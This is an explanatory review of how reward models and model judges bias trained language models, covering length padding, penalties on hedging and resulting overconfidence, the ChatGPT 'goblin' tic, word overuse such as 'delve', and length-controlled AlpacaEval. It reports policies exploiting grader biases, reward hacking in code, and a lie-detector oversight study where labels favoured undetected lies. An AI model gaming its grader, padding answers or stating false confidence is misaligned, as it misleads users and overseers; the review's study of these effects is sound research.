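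The judge's instructions may have influenced that preference. Under the prompt for judging without a rubric, the judge had to rate conciseness before giving an overall rating, and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Ryu and colleagues used this prompt for their main results, then tried a prompt from another study on some of their policies. One policy, whose answers averaged about 6,700 characters, won 14.3% of comparisons with the starting model under the first prompt and 65.2% under the second. They did not report results for the standard rubric policy under the second prompt, so it is unclear how much of that policy's 97% loss rate depends on the instructions.

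Judges can also disagree completely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

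In science, whether training appears to have helped or harmed depends on the judge. The medical result is more secure, because both judges preferred the untrained model and it also scored better on the physicians' criteria. However, a model applied those criteria, and one of the two for the feverish baby is that the referral not be buried in verbose text, so the physician score partly measures padding.

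On writing tasks, both judges strongly preferred the trained model, even though the writing rubrics also rewarded additions. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised the reward by 18.9 points, almost as much as in medicine (22.7 points). *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the writing policies may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but leaves the question open.

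## Do trained models come to sound more confident than they are accurate?

Several kinds of grader mark down answers that express doubt, even when the answers are correct. It is less clear that training on such graders makes a policy overconfident. In the most direct test, from 2024, the result depended on whether the policy had to state its confidence during training.

### Calibration and three meanings of confidence

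A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Confidence can mean three things here. Stated confidence is a figure or phrase the model writes when asked, such as "Confidence: 8" on a scale of 10. Probability-based confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, which users normally don't see. An assertive tone is confidence conveyed by wording. "The answer is C" sounds more confident than "I'm not sure, but I think it's C", though both give the same answer, and a model can write the first while giving C a probability of only 55%.

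The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\big|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, the error is 10 points. A low error doesn't make the confidence useful. A model that reports 76% confidence on every question and gets 76% of them right has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. A second measure, the AUC, shows how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence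 than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence carries no information.

Reinforcement learning tends to raise probability-based confidence regardless of how the grader scores tone. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the grader's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, the grader scores A higher by 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy then gives A about 92%. That increase may be justified if the grader reliably identifies the right answer. But its size depends on the score gap and $\beta$, and neither is an estimate of the chance that A is correct.

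### Errors that raters miss

People checking facts are more likely to miss errors in assertive answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to ask the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

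| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Tentative | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers got the order of error rates backward. They marked errors most often in the tentative answers, which had the fewest by the researchers' count, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages are rough, and they knew the hypothesis they were testing. But the crowdworkers marked errors in assertive answers less than a tenth as often as the researchers did, a gap too large for sampling error to explain.

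A separate group's ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show a bias. But together with the missed errors, it suggests that preference data from hurried raters will favor confident mistakes over cautious ones.

### How graders score a hedge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how model judges respond to expressions of confidence and doubt. GPT-4o inserted phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" into answers to factual questions, and people checked the results. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the edited answer, then decided whether the edited answer was correct. The table shows what share of 844 correct answers written by GPT-4 the judges accepted.

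| Judge | Plain | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct answers that contained a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. Hedges hardly affected GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. The penalty was smaller when judges compared two answers. GPT-4o picked the correct one 93.3% of the time when both were stated plainly and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged.

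Most of the judges also preferred plain wording to openly assertive wording, so the advantage in this experiment came from leaving out doubt. This doesn't necessarily contradict the preference for an affirmative tone in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because a generally positive manner is different from an inserted phrase like "very confidently", which can sound odd.

Some of the penalty may be fair. One of the inserted hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge could read as a partial refusal. Human judges didn't read the hedges that way. Given the same reference answers, they judged 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones correctly, though they saw only 100 in each style. Raters without a reference answer, like Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, might well react differently.

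The judge, GPT-4o, also penalized hedging in wrong answers. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 11.4% when they were hedged, a drop of 6.5 points, compared with 19.0 points for correct answers. A policy trained with this judge as the grader would therefore earn more reward on average by dropping the hedge, however unsure it was.

Reward models also create an incentive to sound confident. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on answers phrased as "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". When both versions gave the same wrong answer, all five models preferred the direct one. When the models compared a correct answer with a wrong one, hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

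The study also attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked which label each reward model scored highest. A good reward model would prefer high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on those it gets wrong. The correlation between the preferred label and the reward model's own correctness ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, so even the best of the five only weakly rewarded matching confidence to accuracy.

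### Stated confidence after reinforcement learning

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the preference for confident answers both in graders and in the models trained against them. They took answers from a reward-model benchmark, attached a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of each and from 0 to 3 to another, and had graders compare the copies. The reward model ArmoRM and a DPO-trained model used as a grader both consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer.

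Next they trained Llama 3 8B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. The ordinary run used prompts that didn't mention confidence. In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked the policy to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, and the same reward model graded the answer and the rating together. Two more runs used corrected rewards. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, when the models answered without reasoning step by step.

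| Test | SFT model | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | Corrected reward model | Corrected reward formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
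| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

In Leng and colleagues' Llama results, ordinary PPO lowered the calibration error in 9 of 12 cases (six tests, each with and without step-by-step reasoning), while PPO with confidence prompts raised it in 9 of 12. They nevertheless write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. That description fits Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, better. Ordinary PPO raised Mistral's error in five of six cases on the first three tests in the table, though by at most 1.4 points.

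Adding accuracy to calibration error gives an estimate of the Llama models' average confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals average confidence minus accuracy, so the sum is exactly its average confidence. Otherwise the sum is an upper limit. On CommonsenseQA, it is 92.6% for the SFT model, 93.7% after ordinary PPO and 99.7% after PPO with confidence prompts. Ordinary PPO thus raised stated confidence by about one point while accuracy rose by nearly five, from 71.8% to 76.4%, so calibration improved. With confidence prompts, the policy apparently learned to report near-certainty almost every time. Its AUC was 0.51, so its ratings were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

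The contrast fits how models learn other habits, since training can only reinforce what the policy writes. In the ordinary run, the policy had little reason to write a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had few chances to affect training. Once the prompts included a request for a score, every high number could earn extra reward.

The first correction retrained the reward model. Leng and colleagues attached a high score $h$ and a low score $l$ to both the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ in each preference pair, and minimized

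$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big).$$

This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The method needs no answer key, but it assumes that the chosen answer is usually more accurate, which Hosking and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt. The corrected run used the same prompts as the run with confidence prompts and differed only in its reward model. The drop in error from 22.2 to 12.1 points on CommonsenseQA is therefore good evidence that the reward model's bias had caused much of the overconfidence.

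The second correction left the reward model alone and changed the formula. It removed the confidence score from the answer, had the reward model score what remained as $\hat r$, and compared $\hat r$ with a running average $\Delta$ of earlier scores:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Take an average of 1.0. An answer that scores 2.0 earns 2.8 if the policy stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 20%. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with 90% confidence and +0.6 with 20%. Confidence pays when the answer is better than average and costs reward when it is worse.

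The formula still doesn't reward honest probabilities. Because the reward is linear in $s$, the policy does best by stating 100% whenever it expects to beat the average and 0% whenever it doesn't, even if it expects to be right 70% of the time. The calibration error fell anyway, perhaps because training stopped well short of that extreme.

Neither correction reduced general quality much. On Arena-Hard, ordinary PPO scored 14.6, the corrected reward model 14.1 and the corrected formula 13.7, compared with 10.0 for the SFT model.

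### Newer models and rubrics

Tests of newer models find that they express too little doubt, but the tests don't compare them with versions from before reinforcement learning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They stated most of the others plainly, and only 2.1% of the wrong answers had an openly assertive tone. The models hedged less often when they were right (11.1% of answers), but sorting answers by tone separated right from wrong only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.56). When a question left out something essential, such as which person or place it referred to, the models pointed this out or stated an assumption before answering in only 27 of 471 attempts.

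*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested whether 11 leading models would abstain when wrong answers were penalized. The models were told the penalty and asked to maximize their expected score. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses 100 and an abstention earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Yet as the penalty rose from 1 to 100, abstentions stayed close to zero and the rate of wrong answers barely changed. The paper attributes this partly to training, because a reward that checks only correctness gives a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance the same score. Under such a reward, guessing never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better, whether or not graders care about tone.

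A rubric meant to prevent other faults can also encourage models to sound too confident. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025, describes a rubric that forbids answers from opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. The second rule targets the kind of self-praise that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted as a bias in their judge. The Kimi K2 team warns that its rubric may favor answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. The report presents this as a warning, not as a measured effect of training.

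### Rewards that favor other tones

Some rewards can encourage hedging instead of overconfidence. In image captioning, a policy can avoid being marked wrong by writing that a car is "red or orange", which a judge may accept if either color is right. To discourage this, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond the number allowed without penalty, so five extra hedges cut the reward to 0.607 of its original value. The paper doesn't measure how much hedging the policy would learn without the penalty.

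*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studied deception, but the training produced a habit closer to apology. The models were trained on conversations in which an assistant could either disclose an awkward fact or hide it. A lie detector used the model's internal activity to flag suspect answers. The simulated labels favored undetected lies over the truth about 73% of the time, but flagged lies only about 12% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels then graded the policy.

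GPT-4o reviewed the trained models' answers for stock phrasing. Nearly all the answers from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, opened with "Unfortunately", continued with "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then followed with "However". Many of these answers were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a phrasing that earned high rewards regardless of content. Honesty in these conversations often meant disclosing bad news, so the phrasing of a disclosure plausibly became a shortcut to the reward.

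The Llama models showed only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly" and closing with an offer of more information, so the template comes from one very small model. Supervised training on the preferred answers, before reinforcement learning, may have started it. The template is not a hedge, because "I must inform you" expresses no doubt about the fact that follows. But it is far from the assured, upbeat tone that people associate with chat assistants, and it grew in a setting where the labels often rewarded disclosure.

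### How the evidence compares with the evidence on length

Graders penalize hedging at least as consistently as they reward length. In *One Bias After Another*, several newer reward models penalized verbose solutions while an older one favored them, but all five models tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged one. However, the model judges in these hedging tests date from 2024 or earlier, and by 2026 judges' treatment of hedging may have changed as much as their treatment of padding has.

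There is much less evidence on trained policies. Singhal and colleagues ran several experiments that traced the growth in length to the reward model. The closest equivalent for confidence is an experiment in which Leng and colleagues changed the reward model and tested the effect on two small models, using confidence scores that the prompt had asked for. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

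Length is also easier to study than overconfidence. Measuring length only requires counting tokens, but judging overconfidence requires knowing which answers are right, so most calibration tests use questions with an answer key. Model judges mostly grade answers to open-ended questions that don't have one. Researchers could still count the hedges in a policy's ordinary answers before and after reinforcement learning and check whether the hedges that disappear came from wrong answers, but none of these studies did so.

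## Does a rewarded style stay where it was rewarded?

Developers sometimes reward a style only under particular instructions, expecting the model to use it only then. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward for one optional ChatGPT personality, "Nerdy", favored answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and the model began to mention them in other conversations too.

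### Goblins in ChatGPT

The creatures usually appeared as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic" among the phrases users reported. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

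A larger rise with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. When users chose the Nerdy personality, ChatGPT was given a system prompt (standing instructions read before the user's message) asking it to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

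This concentration doesn't by itself show that training is responsible, because a prompt that asks for playfulness might bring out goblins in any model. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI therefore compared answers that its model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word, because a question about fantasy games is likely to bring up goblins whatever the reward. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

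This comparison is close to what an algorithm such as GRPO responds to, but it does not isolate the effect of the word "goblin". An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may be what raised the reward. The policy would learn to mention goblins either way, since an update reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer.

OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21). Even with 21, if the datasets were independent, a reward unaffected by the words would favor them that often by chance only about 1% of the time. The preference was therefore probably real, but it could have been strong or slight.

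OpenAI also doesn't say what kind of grader it used. It refers only to a "reward signal", which could mean a reward model or a model judge. Mother Jones explains reinforcement learning in terms of high rankings from human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions no human raters. The case is good evidence that a reward for style can favor an unintended feature. It can't show whether model judges are especially prone to this, or whether the preference for goblins came from people's choices, the grader's instructions or the grader's underlying model.

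### The same growth without the prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit spread anyway, it tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. If mentions had tripled from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt, they would have risen from about 0.02% to 0.06% without it. Proportional growth explains how a habit can spread beyond one personality and still seem peculiar to it.

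OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. Another reward that favored creature words under every prompt could have produced the same parallel growth. OpenAI's audit makes this less likely, because only the Nerdy reward stood out. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI reports no such run.

### How rewarded answers become training data

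Developers may use answers written during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the next model to imitate them. OpenAI describes a loop in which playful answers, some containing a verbal tic, earn high rewards. The tic then becomes more common in the model's output, and that output goes into later fine-tuning data.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises mentions of goblins from 1 in every 1,000 answers to 4. If developers keep only the better-scoring answers for fine-tuning, and an answer that mentions goblins is twice as likely to be kept, the new data will contain about 8 per 1,000. A model that imitates this data starts its own reinforcement learning with the habit eight times as common as it was originally, so the reward can reinforce it more often. About 6% of groups of eight answers would include a mention of goblins, compared with 0.8% at the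 original rate.

Training a model on an earlier model's answers can also spread a habit beyond the prompt that produced it. If the developers store a Nerdy answer without its system prompt, the next model learns it as an example of how to answer in general. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts with the answers.

OpenAI uses the loop to explain why GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and further investigation found similar tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had already retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 had dropped, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was also used in that training,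 so readers can't tell how much of the habit came from the data and how much from further reinforcement.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. For GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This instruction suppresses the words without removing the learned tendency.

### What outsiders could check

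All the evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI, which trained the models. Nobody else can repeat its audit, because only OpenAI can see the rewards, the answers from training and the fine-tuning data. There is some outside evidence for the rise itself. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post from before OpenAI's explanation, quotes the operators of Chatbot Arena as saying that words such as "goblin" and "gremlin" had become more common in GPT models' answers on their site.

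The post's author then tried to reproduce the habit and mostly failed. The author asked five GPT models, ten times each, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Only 2 of the 50 replies mentioned goblins, and neither came from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The author took this as some evidence against reinforcement learning as the cause. However, the test could easily miss a rare habit. If 1% of a model's replies mentioned goblins, a set of ten replies would contain no mention about 90% of the time. Short questions about fantasy are also unlikely to prompt the metaphors that users had noticed.

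### Controlled tests of the spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the goblin case experimentally in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on answers that always included the word "goblin", each time under one of 15 system prompts, then tested the models under the other prompts. They used supervised training, so their results bear more directly on the reuse of answers than on the original reward.

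They measure how well a habit stays confined to its training prompt by taking its rate under that prompt and subtracting its average rate under other prompts that don't ask for it. They call the difference narrowness. If a model mentions goblins in 95% of answers under the training prompt and 30% elsewhere, the narrowness is 65 points. Narrowness varied widely with the training prompt. Goblins learned under "You are a helpful assistant" appeared under almost all prompts, while those learned under some more distinctive prompts mostly appeared only under the training prompt.

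Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt, so changing this character in training affects answers under other prompts too. Before any fine-tuning, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no system prompt. The further apart the two were, the more a habit later trained under that prompt stayed confined to it. Across four habits, including goblins and sycophancy, the correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

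Earlier training also mattered. In one test, the researchers first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text the same way under a playful system prompt as with no system prompt. They then taught it a habit under the playful prompt.

| Habit taught under the playful prompt | Narrowness without the earlier training | Narrowness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Sycophancy | 26.0 | 5.6 |
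| Reward hacking in code | 18.5 | −0.1 |

Earlier training toward other characters' answers also widened the spread in most cases, but by less. Goblin mentions stayed fairly narrow even after the earlier training, so a playful prompt doesn't guarantee the leakage that OpenAI saw. But narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points when the model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, partly because such a model already mentions goblins everywhere. OpenAI's later models may have been in a similar position if their fine-tuning data had already taught them to mention the creatures in ordinary answers.

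A reward can also change traits other than the one it targets. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, increased 24 traits one at a time by several methods, including GRPO with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. On average, the other traits shifted by about a quarter as much as the target. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of these shifts correlated only weakly with the results of supervised training (about 0.35 at best), so a developer can't expect to predict them from a description of the reward. The same judge scored every trait, so some of the measured spread may come from the judge's associations between traits, even though the researchers removed overlapping questions.

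### "Delve" and human preferences

Well before the goblins, readers had noticed that chat models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". The habit spread to published science, and according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an analysis of excess vocabulary implies that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, were processed with a language model.

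Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words and looked for the cause. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which is evidence against the training text being the source. A comparison of Llama 2 with its chat version was consistent with human feedback playing a role. But their experiment with raters was inconclusive, partly because the participants seemed to have grown wary of "delve".

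Their follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), tested human preferences more directly. Juzek and Ward first had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the instruct version also had supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

| Word | Base model, uses per million words | Instruct model, uses per million words |
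|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million means about one use in the base model's entire output, so the exact ratios are unreliable. "Radar" probably appears because a few of the abstracts were about radar. Still, of the 814 words that the instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in the instruct model's output than in the human originals. The comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI's search of GPT-5.5's data shows that fine-tuning examples can also contain a verbal tic.

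The researchers therefore asked whether people prefer these words. They had the instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, then chose 30 length-matched pairs in which one version had many of the favored words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. After dropping participants who failed attention checks or answered too fast, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

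Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for that model, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The significance they report for it comes from a test against zero, not against 50%. The preference may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than they report.

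The experiment also excluded "delve" and the other best-known words, since people might recognize them. When the favored version contained "nuanced", it won only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because that word had become conspicuous too. Juzek and Ward argue that training can amplify a very slight preference into heavy overuse, which fits what happened with length and lists. They tested whether raters have the preference, but didn't train a model on the ratings to see whether overuse follows. OpenAI did see a habit grow under a reward, but had no explanation of why the grader rewarded goblins.

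### Habits that no word gives away

The word "goblin" was almost ideal for an investigation. It is rare in ordinary answers, a text search finds it, and investigators can compare the rewards of answers to the same task with and without it. Even so, someone had to judge which uses of such words were tics, and OpenAI decided that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Length is as easy to count as mentions of goblins, but every answer has some length, and a search can't pick out the unnecessary part. Sentence patterns are even harder to trace. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines models' overuse of a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a phrase to strengthen it, as in "good, indeed excellent". It attributes the habit to preference training only by analogy with "delve", and acknowledges that it didn't compare models from before and after that training. OpenAI's first investigation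 began with a complaint that GPT-5.1 sounded overfamiliar. OpenAI found the source of the goblins, but its account doesn't explain the overfamiliar tone.

A judge's preference can, in principle, pass to a policy without any visible sign in the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small models that wrote only invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, such as elephants, and the reward was based on the probability it assigned to each text. In 17 of the 46 valid experiments, the trained model's preference shifted detectably toward that animal. The shifts were tiny, often too small to change which animal the model named when asked, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

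## Can evaluations separate length and style from quality?

If a benchmark's judge favors longer answers, a model can climb the ranking by writing more. Rankings based on human votes have the same weakness, because people also tend to choose longer answers. Since 2024, several ranking operators have tried to estimate how each model would score if its answers matched its rivals' in length (length control), or in length and formatting (style control). They fit a statistical model to the results, without changing the answers or votes, and calculate what it predicts for answers of equal length.

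### A win rate at equal length

The first widely used length correction was for AlpacaEval, the benchmark of 805 prompts described earlier. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and judged the comparisons. For each prompt, it gave a probability that the tested model's answer was better, and the average of these probabilities was the model's win rate. The benchmark's designers did not correct for length at first because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once developers began competing for places on the leaderboard, it became clear they could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

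Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and prompt $x$, it puts the probability that the model's answer wins at

$$P = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b \;+\; \phi_m \tanh\!\big(\Delta / s\big) \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

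The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The last term accounts for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each prompt, since the baseline might, for example, be much better at programming than at anything else.

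The tanh function flattens as its input grows, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth. A length difference of one standard deviation gives a value of 0.76, and a difference of two gives only 0.96.

Once they have fitted the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts:

$$\text{controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big].$$

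Suppose a model has an advantage of 0.2 over the baseline and a length coefficient of 0.8, and ignore the differences between prompts. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the regression predicts a win with probability $\sigma(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.76) \approx 69\%$. At equal length it predicts $\sigma(0.2) \approx 55\%$.

The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 55% into 45%. A win rate divided by length would usually have neither property. Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fit each model's other coefficients separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

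### One model, three lengths

Dubois and colleagues tested how far length alone could move a score by running several models with three prompts: the ordinary one, one that asked them to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and one that asked for as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
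|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points depending on one sentence added to the prompt. After the correction, it varied by less than 10 points.

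The terms of the regression add up on the scale of log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so that scale better shows how much the correction attributed to length. The verbose version's raw win rate of 64.3% corresponds to log-odds of 0.59, and its controlled rate of 51.6% to 0.06. The correction thus attributed about 0.52 of the 0.59, or nearly nine-tenths of the verbose version's advantage, to length. This is an approximation, because each win rate is an average over prompts with different probabilities, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds.

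The same conversion gives different results for other models. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its raw log-odds by 0.55 over the standard prompt and its controlled log-odds by 0.25, so nearly half of the gain remained after the correction, while none of Mixtral's did. Claude may have used the extra length to add something useful while Mixtral padded, or the correction may have fitted one model better than the other. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because nobody compared the contents of the short and long answers.

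GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still lost to its standard answers after the correction, with a win rate of 41.9%. The shorter answers may have left out things that mattered. If they did, a good evaluation should still score them lower.

The correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Claude 3 Opus rose five places, from 29.0% to 40.4%. One of the biggest losers near the top was a version of Mistral that Snorkel, an AI company, had trained with direct preference optimization. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and only the one that a reward model scored highest was submitted. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues note that the largest losses in rank were among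 open models trained on preferences, which fits the idea that these models had exploited the judge's bias toward length. The leaderboard can't prove this because it doesn't include versions of the same models from before that training.

Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though with so few models the increase is not quite conclusive ($p = 0.07$). Chatbot Arena made no correction for length at the time, and its voters like long answers too. The higher correlation is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts had depended on length more than the voters' did. But it can't show that the corrected score measures quality independently of length, because Chatbot Arena's ranking also reflected some preference for length.

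### Style control in Chatbot Arena

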